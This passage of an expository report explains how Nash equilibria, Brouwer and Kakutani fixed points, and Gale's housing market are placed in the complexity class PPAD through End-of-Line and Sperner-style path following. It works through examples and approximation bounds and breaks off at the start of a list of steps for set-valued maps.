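# How equilibrium problems are placed in PPAD through Brouwer and Kakutani fixed points

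## Search problems with guaranteed solutions, PPAD and the two fixed-point theorems

In game theory and economics, an equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Examples include a choice of strategies from which no player wants to depart and a list of prices at which demand does not exceed supply. Mathematicians usually prove that equilibria exist with a fixed-point theorem. They define a map whose fixed points (points the map sends to themselves) are exactly the equilibria, then cite a theorem that every map of that kind has a fixed point. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a complexity class for the search problems of finding the solutions that such proofs show to exist. Researchers have since placed many equilibrium problems in PPAD by reworking their existence proofs.

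The standard example is a finite game. Each player i has a finite list of pure strategies and a payoff uᵢ for every combination of choices. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and a profile x contains one mixed strategy for each player. In a Nash equilibrium no player can raise his or her expected payoff by switching alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has one. In one version of the proof he used the map

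F(x)ᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ + max{0, gᵢⱼ(x)}) / (1 + Σₗ max{0, gᵢₗ(x)}),

where xᵢⱼ is the probability that player i puts on strategy j, and gᵢⱼ(x) is what the player would gain by switching to j outright. The map shifts weight towards strategies that would pay better. At an equilibrium no gain is positive, so nothing moves. Conversely, suppose some gain is positive. Among the strategies that the player actually uses, at least one does no better than the player's average, so its numerator stays the same while the denominator exceeds 1, and its weight falls. Such a profile is not a fixed point.

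The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but gives no way to find it. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, trace this to the last step of the usual argument for Brouwer's theorem. The argument produces a sequence of points that F moves less and less. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a fixed point, but in general the argument doesn't identify the subsequence or bound how far along it one has to go to get close to the fixed point.

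### Total search problems and reductions

A search problem consists of a set of inputs and, for each input, a set of solutions. The problem is *total* if every input has at least one solution. In this report, a "total search problem" must also have short solutions that can be checked in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Complexity theorists call the class of all such problems TFNP.

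Nash equilibria need some adjustment before they fit. A two-player game with rational payoffs always has a rational equilibrium with polynomially many digits. With three or more players every equilibrium can be irrational, and then no computer can print one. The usual replacement is an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, a profile x in which no player can gain more than ε by switching alone:

uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(yᵢ; x₋ᵢ) − ε for every player i and every mixed strategy yᵢ,

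where (yᵢ; x₋ᵢ) is the profile in which i plays yᵢ and everyone else plays as before. It is enough to test switches to pure strategies, so checking is easy. The input includes ε in binary. An accuracy of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ therefore adds only about a hundred bits to the input, and a polynomial-time algorithm has to run in time polynomial in log(1/ε), which is far more demanding than polynomial in 1/ε.

A *reduction* from a search problem A to a search problem B consists of two polynomial-time functions, f and g. The function f turns an input of A into an input of B, and g turns any solution of that B-input back into a solution of the original A-input. *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* (Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis, 2022) uses a definition in which g may also take the original input. The B-input may have many solutions, and an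 algorithm for B may return any of them, so g must work for all of them. With such a reduction, a fast algorithm for B yields a fast algorithm for A.

The usual way to argue that a problem is hard is to show that it is NP-complete, but this works badly for total problems. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, presents Megiddo and Papadimitriou's argument for why, using two-player games. Satisfiability is the NP-complete problem of finding true/false values that make a logical formula true, and many formulas have no such values. A reduction from satisfiability to computing a Nash equilibrium would consist of two functions, f and g. The function f would turn each formula into a game, and g would turn any equilibrium of that game into satisfying values or, if there are none, into the answer "no". Every game has an equilibrium, so the game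 built from an unsatisfiable formula would have one too. That equilibrium would be a short certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable, because a checker could recompute the game, confirm the equilibrium, run g and get "no". If every unsatisfiable formula had such a certificate, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

Totality is the only property of games that the argument uses, and without it, equilibrium problems can be NP-hard. Yannakakis (2008) points out in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* that computing the equilibrium with the highest payoff for one of the players is NP-hard, while computing an arbitrary equilibrium is unlikely to be.

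TFNP has no known complete problem, which is an obstacle to showing that Nash equilibrium is the hardest problem in the class. Problems in TFNP have solutions for different reasons. For example, every integer has a factorisation by number theory, and every game has an equilibrium by topology. Roughgarden remarks that nobody knows whether both facts are instances of one generic argument. Papadimitriou proposed sorting total problems by the kind of proof that guarantees a solution, with a separate class for each kind.

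### End-of-Line and the class PPAD

The proof behind PPAD concerns directed graphs in which every node has at most one incoming and at most one outgoing edge. Such a graph consists of isolated nodes, closed cycles and paths. Every path has two ends, so the number of ends is even. A graph with one known end must therefore have another.

This problem is computationally interesting only when the graph is too large to write down, so the input describes the graph with two circuits, one for the next node and one for the previous node. Definitions differ slightly in their conventions without changing the class. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) gives the following definition.

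The input to **End-of-Line** is a pair of Boolean circuits, S (successor) and P (predecessor), each mapping r bits to r bits. They satisfy P(0ʳ) = 0ʳ and S(0ʳ) ≠ 0ʳ, where 0ʳ is the all-zero string. A solution is a string v with P(S(v)) ≠ v, or a string v ≠ 0ʳ with S(P(v)) ≠ v.

The nodes are the 2ʳ bit strings. There is an edge from u to a different node v when both circuits agree on it, that is, when S(u) = v and P(v) = u. A node that is its own successor has no outgoing edge, and one that is its own predecessor has no incoming edge. The conditions on 0ʳ make it the given start of a path. Here is an instance with r = 3:

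| v | S(v) | P(v) | Place in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 000 | given start of a path |
| 001 | 001 | 110 | end of the path from 110 |
| 010 | 111 | 111 | on a cycle with 111 |
| 011 | 011 | 101 | end of the path from 000 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | isolated |
| 101 | 011 | 000 | middle of a path |
| 110 | 001 | 110 | start of a second path |
| 111 | 010 | 010 | on a cycle with 010 |

The successor circuit leads from 000 to 101 and then to 011, where the path ends. Since S(011) = 011 and P(011) = 101, we have P(S(011)) = 101 ≠ 011, which makes 011 a solution. Both ends of the separate path from 110 to 001 are also solutions. The first condition holds at 001, and the second holds at 110 because S(P(110)) = S(110) = 001 ≠ 110. This gives three solutions in total. The number of solutions is always odd because the paths have an even number of ends and the given start is not counted as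 a solution.

The two circuits may also be inconsistent. If P(011) is changed to 111, the edge from 101 to 011 disappears, because S(101) is still 011 but P(011) is no longer 101. The path then stops at 101, which is a solution because P(S(101)) = 111, not 101. The node 011 is also a solution, although it is now isolated, because local inconsistencies count as solutions. This makes End-of-Line total without any promise about its input, since any two circuits either describe a proper graph with a second end or are inconsistent at some node.

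*PPAD* ("polynomial parity argument, directed version") is the class of total search problems that reduce in polynomial time to End-of-Line. Proving membership requires a function f that maps each instance of the original problem to two circuits, and a function g that maps any end of any path to a solution of that instance, including ends of paths the reduction's designer did not intend to be followed. If the edges are undirected, the resulting class is PPA, which contains PPAD. If only the final nodes of paths count as solutions, the resulting class is PPADS, which also seems to be larger than PPAD.

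Walking the path from 0ʳ can take too many steps to be practical, even though each step needs only one evaluation of S and one of P. Circuits with a few thousand gates can describe a graph on strings of 100 bits, which has about 10³⁰ nodes, and a path may run through most of them. At a billion steps a second, the walk would take some 40 trillion years. The same difficulty arises when the graph comes from a fixed-point problem. For a well-behaved map on a square, *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)* (Farina, 2024) estimates that the grid needs about 1/ε points along each side, while ε itself takes up only about log(1/ε) bits of the input.

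Following the path step by step is slow, but a different method might still solve End-of-Line quickly. Yannakakis cites the example of linear programming, where the simplex method also moves step by step and takes exponential time under many of its rules, yet entirely different methods run in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method for End-of-Line, and nobody can currently rule one out, since a proof that PPAD contains a problem with no polynomial-time algorithm would also prove P ≠ NP. There is strong evidence of hardness in an idealised setting where all parties can query one shared random function. In that setting, Fleming, Göös and colleagues constructed PPAD instances on which any solver making polynomially many queries succeeds with only negligible probability (*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model*, 2026).

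### Brouwer's theorem

**Brouwer's theorem.** Let D be a nonempty, compact, convex subset of d-dimensional space, and let F be a continuous function from D to D. Then there is a point x in D with F(x) = x.

Compact means closed and bounded, so D contains its boundary and fits inside a ball of finite radius. Convex means that D contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The theorem has simple counterexamples if either hypothesis is dropped.

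- If F may leave D, then x ↦ x + 2 on the interval [0, 1] has no fixed point.
- If D is unbounded, x ↦ x + 1 on the whole line has none.
- If D lacks its boundary, x ↦ x/2 on the open interval (0, 1) has none, because the only candidate is the missing point 0.
- If D is not convex it may have a hole, and a quarter turn of a ring moves every point of the ring.
- If F may jump, send every x up to 1/2 to 1 and every larger x to 0.

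Brouwer's theorem is easy to prove on an interval, and a fixed point is easy to compute there. The difference F(x) − x is at least 0 at the left end of [0, 1] and at most 0 at the right end, so it equals zero somewhere between them, and k steps of repeated halving locate a zero within an interval of length 2⁻ᵏ. In two or more dimensions, F(x) − x is a vector and has no single sign to guide the halving. Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial statement about coloured triangulations, replaces the sign argument, and its proof follows a path.

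### Kakutani's theorem

Brouwer's theorem applies to maps with one output for each input, which is awkward in economics because a player with two equally good replies has no single best reply. A *set-valued map*, or correspondence, sends each point x to a set F(x), such as the set of all best replies. A *Kakutani fixed point* is a point x that belongs to F(x). Papadimitriou and his co-authors recall that Nash used Kakutani's theorem before he noticed that Brouwer's was enough.

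**Kakutani's theorem.** Let D be a nonempty, compact, convex subset of d-dimensional space. Let F be an upper semicontinuous map that sends each x in D to a nonempty, compact, convex subset F(x) of D. Then some x in D satisfies x ∈ F(x).

F is *upper semicontinuous* at x₀ if every open set containing F(x₀) also contains F(x) for all x close enough to x₀. F(x₀) may therefore be much larger than the sets F(x) at nearby points, but those sets must lie close to F(x₀). When the values are closed and D is compact, this is equivalent to F having a *closed graph*, meaning that if xₙ tends to x and points yₙ ∈ F(xₙ) tend to y, then y ∈ F(x). If every F(x) is a single point, upper semicontinuity is ordinary continuity and Kakutani's theorem becomes Brouwer's.

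A traffic example shows what the hypotheses do. Many drivers choose between two identical roads, A and B, and each wants the emptier one. Let x be the share of drivers on A, and let F(x) be the set of shares on A that could result if everyone responded to x. If x < 1/2, everyone wants A, so F(x) = {1}. If x > 1/2, everyone wants B, so F(x) = {0}. If x = 1/2, the drivers are indifferent and any split is possible, so F(1/2) = [0, 1].

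In the unit square, the graph runs along the top edge to the middle, drops straight down, and continues along the bottom edge to the right. Fixed points lie where the graph meets the diagonal from bottom left to top right, which happens only at x = 1/2, halfway down the drop.

Now suppose that indifferent drivers must all do the same thing, so that F(1/2) = {0, 1}. Only the two endpoints of the vertical drop remain. The graph is still closed, but F(1/2) is no longer convex. The diagonal now passes between the endpoints without meeting the graph, so F has no fixed point.

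Suppose instead that indifferent drivers always take A, so that F(1/2) = {1}. Every value is then a single point, and so convex. But the bottom edge of the graph approaches (1/2, 0) from the right without containing it, so the graph is not closed, and the diagonal again passes through without meeting it. This second failure is more troublesome for computation, because a program that has to return one answer will naturally break ties by a fixed rule, which creates the jump.

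### Points that hardly move and points near a fixed point

A computer can usually find only an approximate fixed point, and "approximate" has two meanings. Both measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. A *weak ε-approximation* is a point x that the map F moves by at most ε, so |F(x) − x| ≤ ε. A *strong ε-approximation* is a point within ε of a true fixed point.

Even in one dimension, a weak approximation can be far from every fixed point. Let F(x) = x + (1 − x)/1000 on [0, 1]. Its only fixed point is 1. F moves each point of the interval by at most 0.001, so every point is a weak approximation with ε = 0.001, including 0, which is as far from the fixed point as possible.

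For this map the cure is to ask for more accuracy. If F moves x by at most 0.0001, then 1 − x is at most 0.1. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that this works for maps that contract distances by a large enough margin. There is even a general theorem that for any one continuous map on a compact convex set and any ε, some δ > 0 makes every weak δ-approximation a strong ε-approximation. But that δ can be absurdly small. Take

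Fₙ(x) = x + ((1 − x)/2)^(2ⁿ),

which a circuit can evaluate with n squarings and a few other operations. Again 1 is the only fixed point. The point 0 now moves by 2^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is a decimal with 308 zeros after the point. To exclude 0 as an answer one would need an ε with about 2ⁿ bits, exponentially longer than the description of the map.

Games with three or more players behave the same way. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Fixed Points of Algebraic Functions* (Etessami, 2008) describes games of size proportional to n in which some ε-Nash equilibria differ from every true equilibrium by almost 1 in some probability, even for ε as small as 2^(−2^(cn)) with a constant c > 0. This cannot happen with two players, because for every δ there is an ε with only polynomially many bits such that every ε-Nash equilibrium lies within δ of a true one.

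Conversely, a method for strong approximation is also a method for weak approximation, as long as the required closeness has polynomially many bits. Suppose x lies within ε/2 of a fixed point x\*, and close enough to it that F(x) and F(x\*) differ by at most ε/2. Since F(x\*) = x\*, F moves x by at most |F(x) − F(x\*)| + |x\* − x| ≤ ε.

Etessami and Yannakakis show that weak approximation is in PPAD whenever the map can be evaluated in polynomial time and is not too steep. Strong approximation for games with three or more players belongs with FIXP, a class of exact fixed-point problems that may well be harder. For games, weak approximation is also the notion with a direct economic meaning, because finding a point that Nash's map barely moves is equivalent to finding an ε-Nash equilibrium, up to a polynomial change in the number of bits of ε. This equivalence is specific to Nash's map. Unlike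 strong approximation, which depends only on the set of true solutions, weak approximation depends on the map chosen to describe them. Each membership proof therefore needs its own argument that a point its map barely moves is an approximate equilibrium in a meaningful sense.

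## From a continuous map to a path: approximate Brouwer fixed points

On an interval, the sign of F(x) − x shows on which side of x to look for a fixed point. On a triangle, we use three colours instead of two signs. Let F be a continuous map from the triangle to itself, and write each point as x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), where the coordinates are at least 0 and sum to 1. The coordinates of F(x) also sum to 1, so unless x is a fixed point, F lowers at least one of them. We colour x with the smallest index i for which Fᵢ(x) < xᵢ. If x is a fixed point, we colour it with the index of its largest coordinate.

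F cannot lower a coordinate that is already 0, so the corner with xᵢ = 1 has colour i, and colour i never appears on the opposite side, where xᵢ = 0. The grid of points whose coordinates are multiples of 1/N cuts the triangle into N² small triangles.

**Sperner's lemma.** Suppose every grid point has colour 1, 2 or 3, and no point with xᵢ = 0 has colour i. Then the number of small triangles with all three colours is odd, so there is at least one.

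In a three-coloured triangle, F lowers a different coordinate at each corner. If the triangle is tiny, F cannot raise any coordinate by much anywhere inside it, because F is continuous. The changes in the three coordinates sum to 0, so F cannot lower any of them by much either, and it moves every point of the triangle only slightly.

### Doors

The proof of the lemma finds a three-coloured triangle by following a path. An edge between neighbouring grid points is a *door* if one end has colour 1 and the other has colour 2. A triangle with all three colours has one door. A triangle with colours 1, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 2 has two doors, and any other triangle has none.

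The walk starts outside the big triangle and enters through a door. If the small triangle behind it has a second door, the walk leaves through that one and continues. It can never return to a triangle, because that would require a third door, so it either ends in a three-coloured triangle or leaves the big triangle again. Outer doors exist only on the side between corners 1 and 2, since each of the other sides lacks one of the two colours. Along that side the colour starts at 1 and finishes at 2, so it changes an odd number of times, and the number of outer doors is odd. Each walk that goes back outside uses two of them, so at least one walk ends inside.

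For example, the map F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₂, x₃, x₁) rotates the triangle by 120 degrees and fixes only its centre. With N = 4 the grid has 15 points. In the picture, corner 1 is at the bottom left, corner 2 at the bottom right and corner 3 at the top.

```
            3
          1   3
        1   3   3
      1   1   2   2
    1   1   2   2   2
```

The second point in the row above the bottom one is (2, 1, 1)/4. F sends it to (1, 1, 2)/4, which lowers the first coordinate, so the point has colour 1. The bottom side has one door, and the path from it runs through three of the sixteen triangles:

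| Step | Corners, in quarters | Colours | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3,1,0), (2,2,0), (2,1,1) | 1, 2, 1 | between (2,2,0) and (2,1,1) |
| 2 | (2,2,0), (2,1,1), (1,2,1) | 2, 1, 2 | between (2,1,1) and (1,2,1) |
| 3 | (2,1,1), (1,2,1), (1,1,2) | 1, 2, 3 | none |

The last triangle surrounds the centre here. In general the path-following method, which Yannakakis credits to Herbert Scarf, guarantees only a weak approximation.

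### Giving the doors a direction

With undirected doors, the argument would place the problem only in PPA. End-of-Line needs two circuits that take only the name of a triangle, without the history of the walk, and determine which door leads forward and which leads back.

The path crosses every door with colour 1 on its left and colour 2 on its right. In a triangle with colours 1, 1, 2, both doors meet at the corner with colour 2. A path that enters with that corner on its right goes around it and leaves with it still on the right, so one door is always the entrance and the other the exit. The same holds in a triangle with colours 1, 2, 2, where the doors meet at the corner with colour 1 and the path keeps it on the left. The exit of one triangle is the entrance of its neighbour, so each triangle has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge.

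The direction also divides the three-coloured triangles into two types. If the colours 1, 2, 3 run anticlockwise, as in the example, the only door is an entrance and a path ends there. If they run clockwise, the door is an exit and a path starts there. Either type counts as a solution to End-of-Line.

End-of-Line has a single given start, but the side between corners 1 and 2 may have several doors. Farina solves this for a square grid by padding the boundary, and the same method works here. We add one row of points below the side, giving the leftmost point colour 1 and the others colour 2. The new strip doesn't contain colour 3, so it creates no new solutions, and its lower edge has exactly one door. The outside region becomes the node 0ʳ, and the triangle behind that door becomes its successor. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) likewise fixes the boundary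 colours so that only one outer door exists, which forces the path to end inside. Roughgarden instead keeps the extra doors and splits the outside region into several nodes.

In d dimensions the small pieces are simplices with d + 1 corners, there are d + 1 colours, and a door is a face whose corners have the colours 1 to d. The sign of a determinant replaces left and right. It gives the orientation of the list made up of the door's corners in order of colour, followed by the simplex's remaining corner. If a simplex has two doors, their lists differ by a swap of the two corners that share a colour. The swap reverses the sign, so again one door is the entrance and the other the exit.

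### Names for exponentially many simplices

The circuits must also compute the neighbour of a simplex quickly. Lock, Qiu and Teytelboym (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of the Housing Market*, use a triangulation due to Kuhn that makes this easy. It cuts a d-dimensional cube of side N into Nᵈ unit cubes, and each unit cube into d! simplices. Each simplex corresponds to one order in which the coordinates can be raised, one at a time, to go from the lowest corner of the unit cube to the highest. The corners of the simplex are the starting corner and the points reached after each step.

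The name of a simplex is therefore a list of d integers and a permutation. With d = 10 and N = 1,000,000 there are about 3.6 × 10⁶⁶ simplices, and 240 bits are enough to name any of them. Crossing a face replaces one corner. If that corner is in the middle of the walk, the neighbour's name differs only by a swap of two consecutive steps in the permutation. If it is the first or last corner, the neighbour's walk starts one step later or earlier. To evaluate S or P, a circuit computes d + 1 colours, finds the exit or the entrance, and makes one such replacement.

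### How fine the mesh must be

Suppose F is *λ-Lipschitz*, meaning that |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ λ|x − y| for all x and y, with distance again measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. Let the points have n coordinates that sum to 1, and take a small simplex with all n colours whose points differ by at most h in any coordinate. Let x be any point of it. For each i, some corner v has colour i, so Fᵢ(v) ≤ vᵢ and

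Fᵢ(x) − xᵢ ≤ (Fᵢ(v) − vᵢ) + |Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(v)| + |vᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ (λ + 1)h.

The n differences Fᵢ(x) − xᵢ sum to 0. If none of them exceeds (λ + 1)h, none can be lower than −(n − 1)(λ + 1)h. Hence

|F(x) − x| ≤ (n − 1)(λ + 1)h,

and x is a weak ε-approximation as soon as h ≤ ε/((n − 1)(λ + 1)).

For the rotation, λ = 1 and n = 3, so the bound is 4h. At h = 1/4 the bound is 1, which gives no information. An accuracy of 0.001 needs N = 4,000 and 16 million triangles. An accuracy of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ needs N = 2¹⁰² and 2²⁰⁴ triangles, but a triangle's name still takes only a little over 200 bits. The reduction can therefore write down the two circuits in polynomial time.

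### What the map must satisfy

The argument uses two properties of F, which Yannakakis defines for a family of maps F_I, one for each input I.

- The family is *polynomially computable* if, for every rational point x, F_I(x) is rational and an algorithm can compute it in time polynomial in the sizes of I and x. The circuits need this to find colours.
- The family is *polynomially continuous* if for every ε there is a δ, with a number of bits polynomial in the sizes of I and ε, such that |x − y| < δ implies |F_I(x) − F_I(y)| < ε. This keeps the names of the simplices short.

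For any family with both properties, the problem of finding a weak ε-approximation is in PPAD. A Lipschitz map qualifies even if its Lipschitz constant λ is exponentially large, since only the number of digits of λ matters. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium for an n-player extensive form* (2014) relies on this. Its maps, for games played over several moves, divide one small probability by another, so their Lipschitz constants can be as large as 2 to the power of a polynomial.

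The traffic map with a fixed tie-breaking rule is easy to compute but jumps at 1/2. A search for two neighbouring grid points with different colours still finds a pair, one on each side of 1/2, but F moves both points by about 1/2 however fine the grid is.

A circuit in the input might also compute a map that breaks the promised Lipschitz bound, and there may be no way to check this in advance. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) therefore defines a problem, General-Brouwer, whose solutions are either weak approximations or pairs of points that break the bound. The membership proof still works because of the inequality above. If x lies in a fully coloured simplex and F moves it by more than the mesh allows, then x and one of the corners must violate the Lipschitz condition.

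### Approximate Nash equilibria

Nash's map, from the previous section, has both properties. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou use it in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) to prove that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is in PPAD for any fixed number of players. For r players with n strategies each and payoffs between 0 and U, they show that the map is Lipschitz with λ = 1 + 2Urn(n + 1). This bound holds because an expected payoff changes by at most Urnδ when every probability changes by at most δ, and the formula for the map adds up such changes.

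A profile consists of one probability distribution per player, so the domain is a product of simplices. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore use a triangulation by van der Laan and Talman in which each step shifts a small fixed amount of one player's probability from one strategy to the next. The colour of a profile is the pair (p, j) for which the map most lowers the probability that player p plays strategy j. The path starts where everyone plays their first strategy and ends at a simplex whose vertices have all n colours of a single player p. These colours are enough to give an approximate fixed point because, by the earlier calculation, the map hardly changes p's probabilities in that simplex. Since the colour marks the largest fall for any player, no other player's probabilities can fall much either.

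We still need to show that a profile which Nash's map barely moves is an approximate equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues prove this by considering two cases, but a shorter version of the argument works for payoffs between 0 and 1. Fix a player, and let xⱼ be the probability of strategy j and gⱼ the gain from switching to j. Let Bⱼ = max{0, gⱼ}, and let B be the sum of all Bⱼ. The map changes xⱼ by (Bⱼ − xⱼB)/(1 + B). Suppose the size of this change is at most ε′ for every j. Since B ≤ n, it follows that |Bⱼ − xⱼB| ≤ η, where η = (n + 1)ε′.

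1. Let t be the total probability of the strategies with gⱼ ≤ 0. For each of them Bⱼ = 0, so xⱼB ≤ η. Adding these up gives tB ≤ nη.
2. The average gain Σxⱼgⱼ is 0, because the player's current payoff is the average of the payoffs of the strategies in use. No gain is below −1, so the positive part ΣxⱼBⱼ is at most t.
3. Since Bⱼ ≥ xⱼB − η, the same sum is at least BΣxⱼ² − η. The squares of n probabilities sum to at least 1/n, so it is at least B/n − η.

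Steps 2 and 3 give B/n ≤ t + η. Multiplying by B and using step 1 gives B²/n ≤ nη + ηB ≤ 2nη, so

B ≤ n√(2(n + 1)ε′).

No single gain exceeds B, so to find an ε-Nash equilibrium it is enough to find a profile that the map moves by at most ε′ = ε²/(2n²(n + 1)). The bound ε′ has about twice as many digits as ε.

Consider a game in which two friends each choose A or B. Each gets 1 if both choose A, 1/2 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each chooses A with probability x. Then the expected payoff is x from choosing A and (1 − x)/2 from choosing B. The game has equilibria at x = 0, x = 1/3 and x = 1. At x = 1/2, A gives 0.5 and B gives 0.25, so the average payoff is 0.375 and the gain from switching to A is 0.125. Nash's map moves x to (0.5 + 0.125)/(1 + 0.125) = 0.556. The table shows this point and three others, along with their movement under a second map.

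| x | Largest gain | Nash's map moves x by | Regularised best response moves x by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.34 | 0.0066 | 0.0043 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.056 | 0.0625 |
| 0.99 | 0.00985 | 0.0000975 | 0.01 |

At x = 0.99 the gain is about a hundred times the movement, and almost exactly the square root of the movement. So the square root in the bound is a property of Nash's map, not a weakness of the proof. It arises because the remaining 1% on strategy B limits both how much a player can gain by dropping B and how much probability the map can still shift.

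The last column uses the *regularised best response*, which Roughgarden presents as an alternative. Each player i moves to the strategy y that maximises uᵢ(y; x₋ᵢ) − ‖y − xᵢ‖², the payoff minus the squared distance from the current strategy. The penalty makes the maximiser unique and the map continuous. At the maximiser, the player's incentive to move further is at most the slope of the penalty, which is proportional to the distance moved. So if the map moves a strategy profile by ε, the profile is an approximate equilibrium with error at most a constant times ε, with no square root. The constant may depend on the game.

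Either map is enough to prove membership in PPAD, because squaring or cubing ε only multiplies its number of digits by a constant. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2014) uses a map with a cube-root loss for games in which a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each strategy but not on who they are. With α strategies, a profile that the map moves by δ is an equilibrium up to α²δ^(1/3), so the proof requires a fixed point of accuracy ε³/α⁶ to get an equilibrium up to ε.

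The grids are far too large for practical use. For two players with two strategies each, payoffs up to 1 and ε = 0.01, the formulas of Daskalakis and colleagues give λ = 25 and about 25 million steps for each player's probability, or about 6 × 10¹⁴ grid points, though each coordinate still fits in 25 bits.

### The housing market and Rainbow-KKM

The colours do not have to come from a map. In a market that David Gale studied in 1984, each of n agents owns a house and wants at most one house after trading. How much an agent will pay may depend on the agent's wealth, so the standard methods for assignment problems do not apply. The input contains an algorithm for each agent i and house j that decides whether i would accept j at given prices. Gale assumed that the set of prices at which i accepts j is closed, that no agent accepts a house whose price has reached some maximum, and that every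 agent accepts at least one house whenever some house is free and no price is above the maximum. An equilibrium consists of prices and an assignment that gives every agent an acceptable house.

Gale proved existence with a covering lemma. A *KKM covering* (after Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz) of a simplex with n corners consists of closed sets C₁, …, Cₙ, one for each corner, such that the sets for the corners of any face together cover that face. The original lemma is that all n sets have a point in common. Gale's version, *Rainbow-KKM*, starts from n coverings, one for each agent. There is then a point x and a way to assign each agent a different corner so that x lies in the set for that corner in the agent's own covering.

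Lock and colleagues turn this into a PPAD proof in two steps. First, they stretch the region of possible prices onto a simplex, so that a house at the maximum price corresponds to a coordinate of 0. The inverse map magnifies distances by at most n², so they require accuracy ε/n² on the simplex. Second, they triangulate the simplex and label every grid point with an agent, so that the n corners of each small simplex have n different agents as labels. The label comes from a weighted sum of the point's coordinates modulo n, which rises by one with each step of Kuhn's walk. The colour of a grid point is the first house that its agent accepts at the corresponding prices.

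Nobody accepts a house at the maximum price, so colour j never appears where the j-th coordinate is 0. This is the condition Sperner's lemma requires, so the path leads to a simplex with n different colours. Its corners belong to n different agents who accept n different houses, which gives the assignment. The prices at the corners are almost the same, so the prices at any corner can be used.

The proof needs no Lipschitz constant because it uses a weak notion of approximation. An agent may refuse the assigned house at the final prices, as long as the agent would accept it at some prices within ε of those. With two agents, repeated halving finds such prices quickly. With three or more, Lock and colleagues show that the problem is as hard as any in PPAD, even if all the agents have identical preferences.

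## Set-valued maps: when one computed point per input is enough

Nash's map and the regularised best response send every strategy profile to a single point. The plain best-response map often sends it to a whole set, because players can be indifferent. Take the traffic example again, but let road A be narrower than road B. If a share x of the drivers uses A, the trip takes 2x hours on A and 1 − x hours on B. The two times are equal at x = 1/3. Below that share everyone prefers A, above it everyone prefers B, and at exactly 1/3 any split is a best response:

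- F(x) = {1} if x < 1/3
- F(x) = [0, 1] if x = 1/3
- F(x) = {0} if x > 1/3

Demand behaves in the same way. A buyer who likes tea and coffee equally spends the whole budget on the cheaper drink, and at equal prices accepts any mixture. Economists therefore often treat excess demand (demand minus supply) as a set-valued map. The standard existence lemma for markets states that if this map satisfies Kakutani's hypotheses and no possible excess demand at prices p has a positive total cost at p, then at some prices one of the possible excess demands has no positive entry, so no good is in short supply. Gourdel, Le Van and colleagues (2026) show in *Hartman–Stampacchia theorems, Gale–Nikaidô–Debreu lemma, and Brouwer and Kakutani fixed-point theorems* that this lemma is equivalent to both Kakutani's theorem and Brouwer's.

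Best responses in finite games fit Kakutani's hypotheses. An average of two best responses is a best response because expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities, and a limit of best responses is a best response because payoffs are continuous. *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* (Kakutani, 1941) applies the theorem to best responses to simplify von Neumann's proof of the minimax theorem for two opposed players. The map it uses sends a pair of strategies (x, y) to all pairs consisting of a best response to y and a best response to x.

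A tie-breaking rule would make the map single-valued but leave it discontinuous, so Brouwer's theorem still wouldn't apply. Fixing a choice in advance can also change the problem in models where the feasible choices depend on the current point, as *On the Complexity of Finding Fixed Points for Set-Valued Contractions* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) points out.

### Papadimitriou's Kakutani problem

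*On the Complexity of the Parity Argument and Other Inefficient Proofs* (Papadimitriou, 1994) introduced both PPAD and the first computational version of Kakutani's theorem. That version builds on the paper's computational version of Brouwer's theorem, in which the input is an integer n and a program. For each point x of the d-dimensional unit cube whose coordinates are multiples of 1/n, the program returns a displacement μ(x) of size at most 1/n², and x + μ(x) must stay in the cube. Linear interpolation extends the map to the rest of the cube, and the task is to find a fixed point.

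In the Kakutani problem, the program returns d + 1 displacements μ₀(x), …, μ_d(x), and the image set F(x) is the simplex with corners x + μᵢ(x). The task is to find an x in F(x). Papadimitriou proves membership in PPAD in one line, remarking that existence follows from a reduction to Brouwer's theorem.

The reduction is immediate if the corners vary linearly between grid points, as the values do in the Brouwer problem. The point x + μ₀(x) then always belongs to F(x), so a fixed point of this single-valued map is a Kakutani fixed point. The reduction is less direct for best-response maps because their corners jump. In the traffic example, the only corner drops from 1 to 0 at 1/3. The reduction still produces a point in this example, but it satisfies a weaker condition.

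Papadimitriou and colleagues have a different objection. They consider a list of corners too restrictive a way to describe the image sets. A disc has no finite list of corners, and a cube in 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. They describe image sets by oracles instead. But the selection argument behind the 1994 corollary uses only one point of each image set. *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2018) relies on this for its course demand map, where a single image set may contain exponentially many grid points.

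### Selecting and interpolating

Let F be a set-valued map on the unit cube that satisfies Kakutani's hypotheses, and suppose an algorithm computes one point of F(v) for each grid point v. The argument has four steps.

1. Cut the cube into small simplices with Kuhn's triangulation, using grid spacing h.
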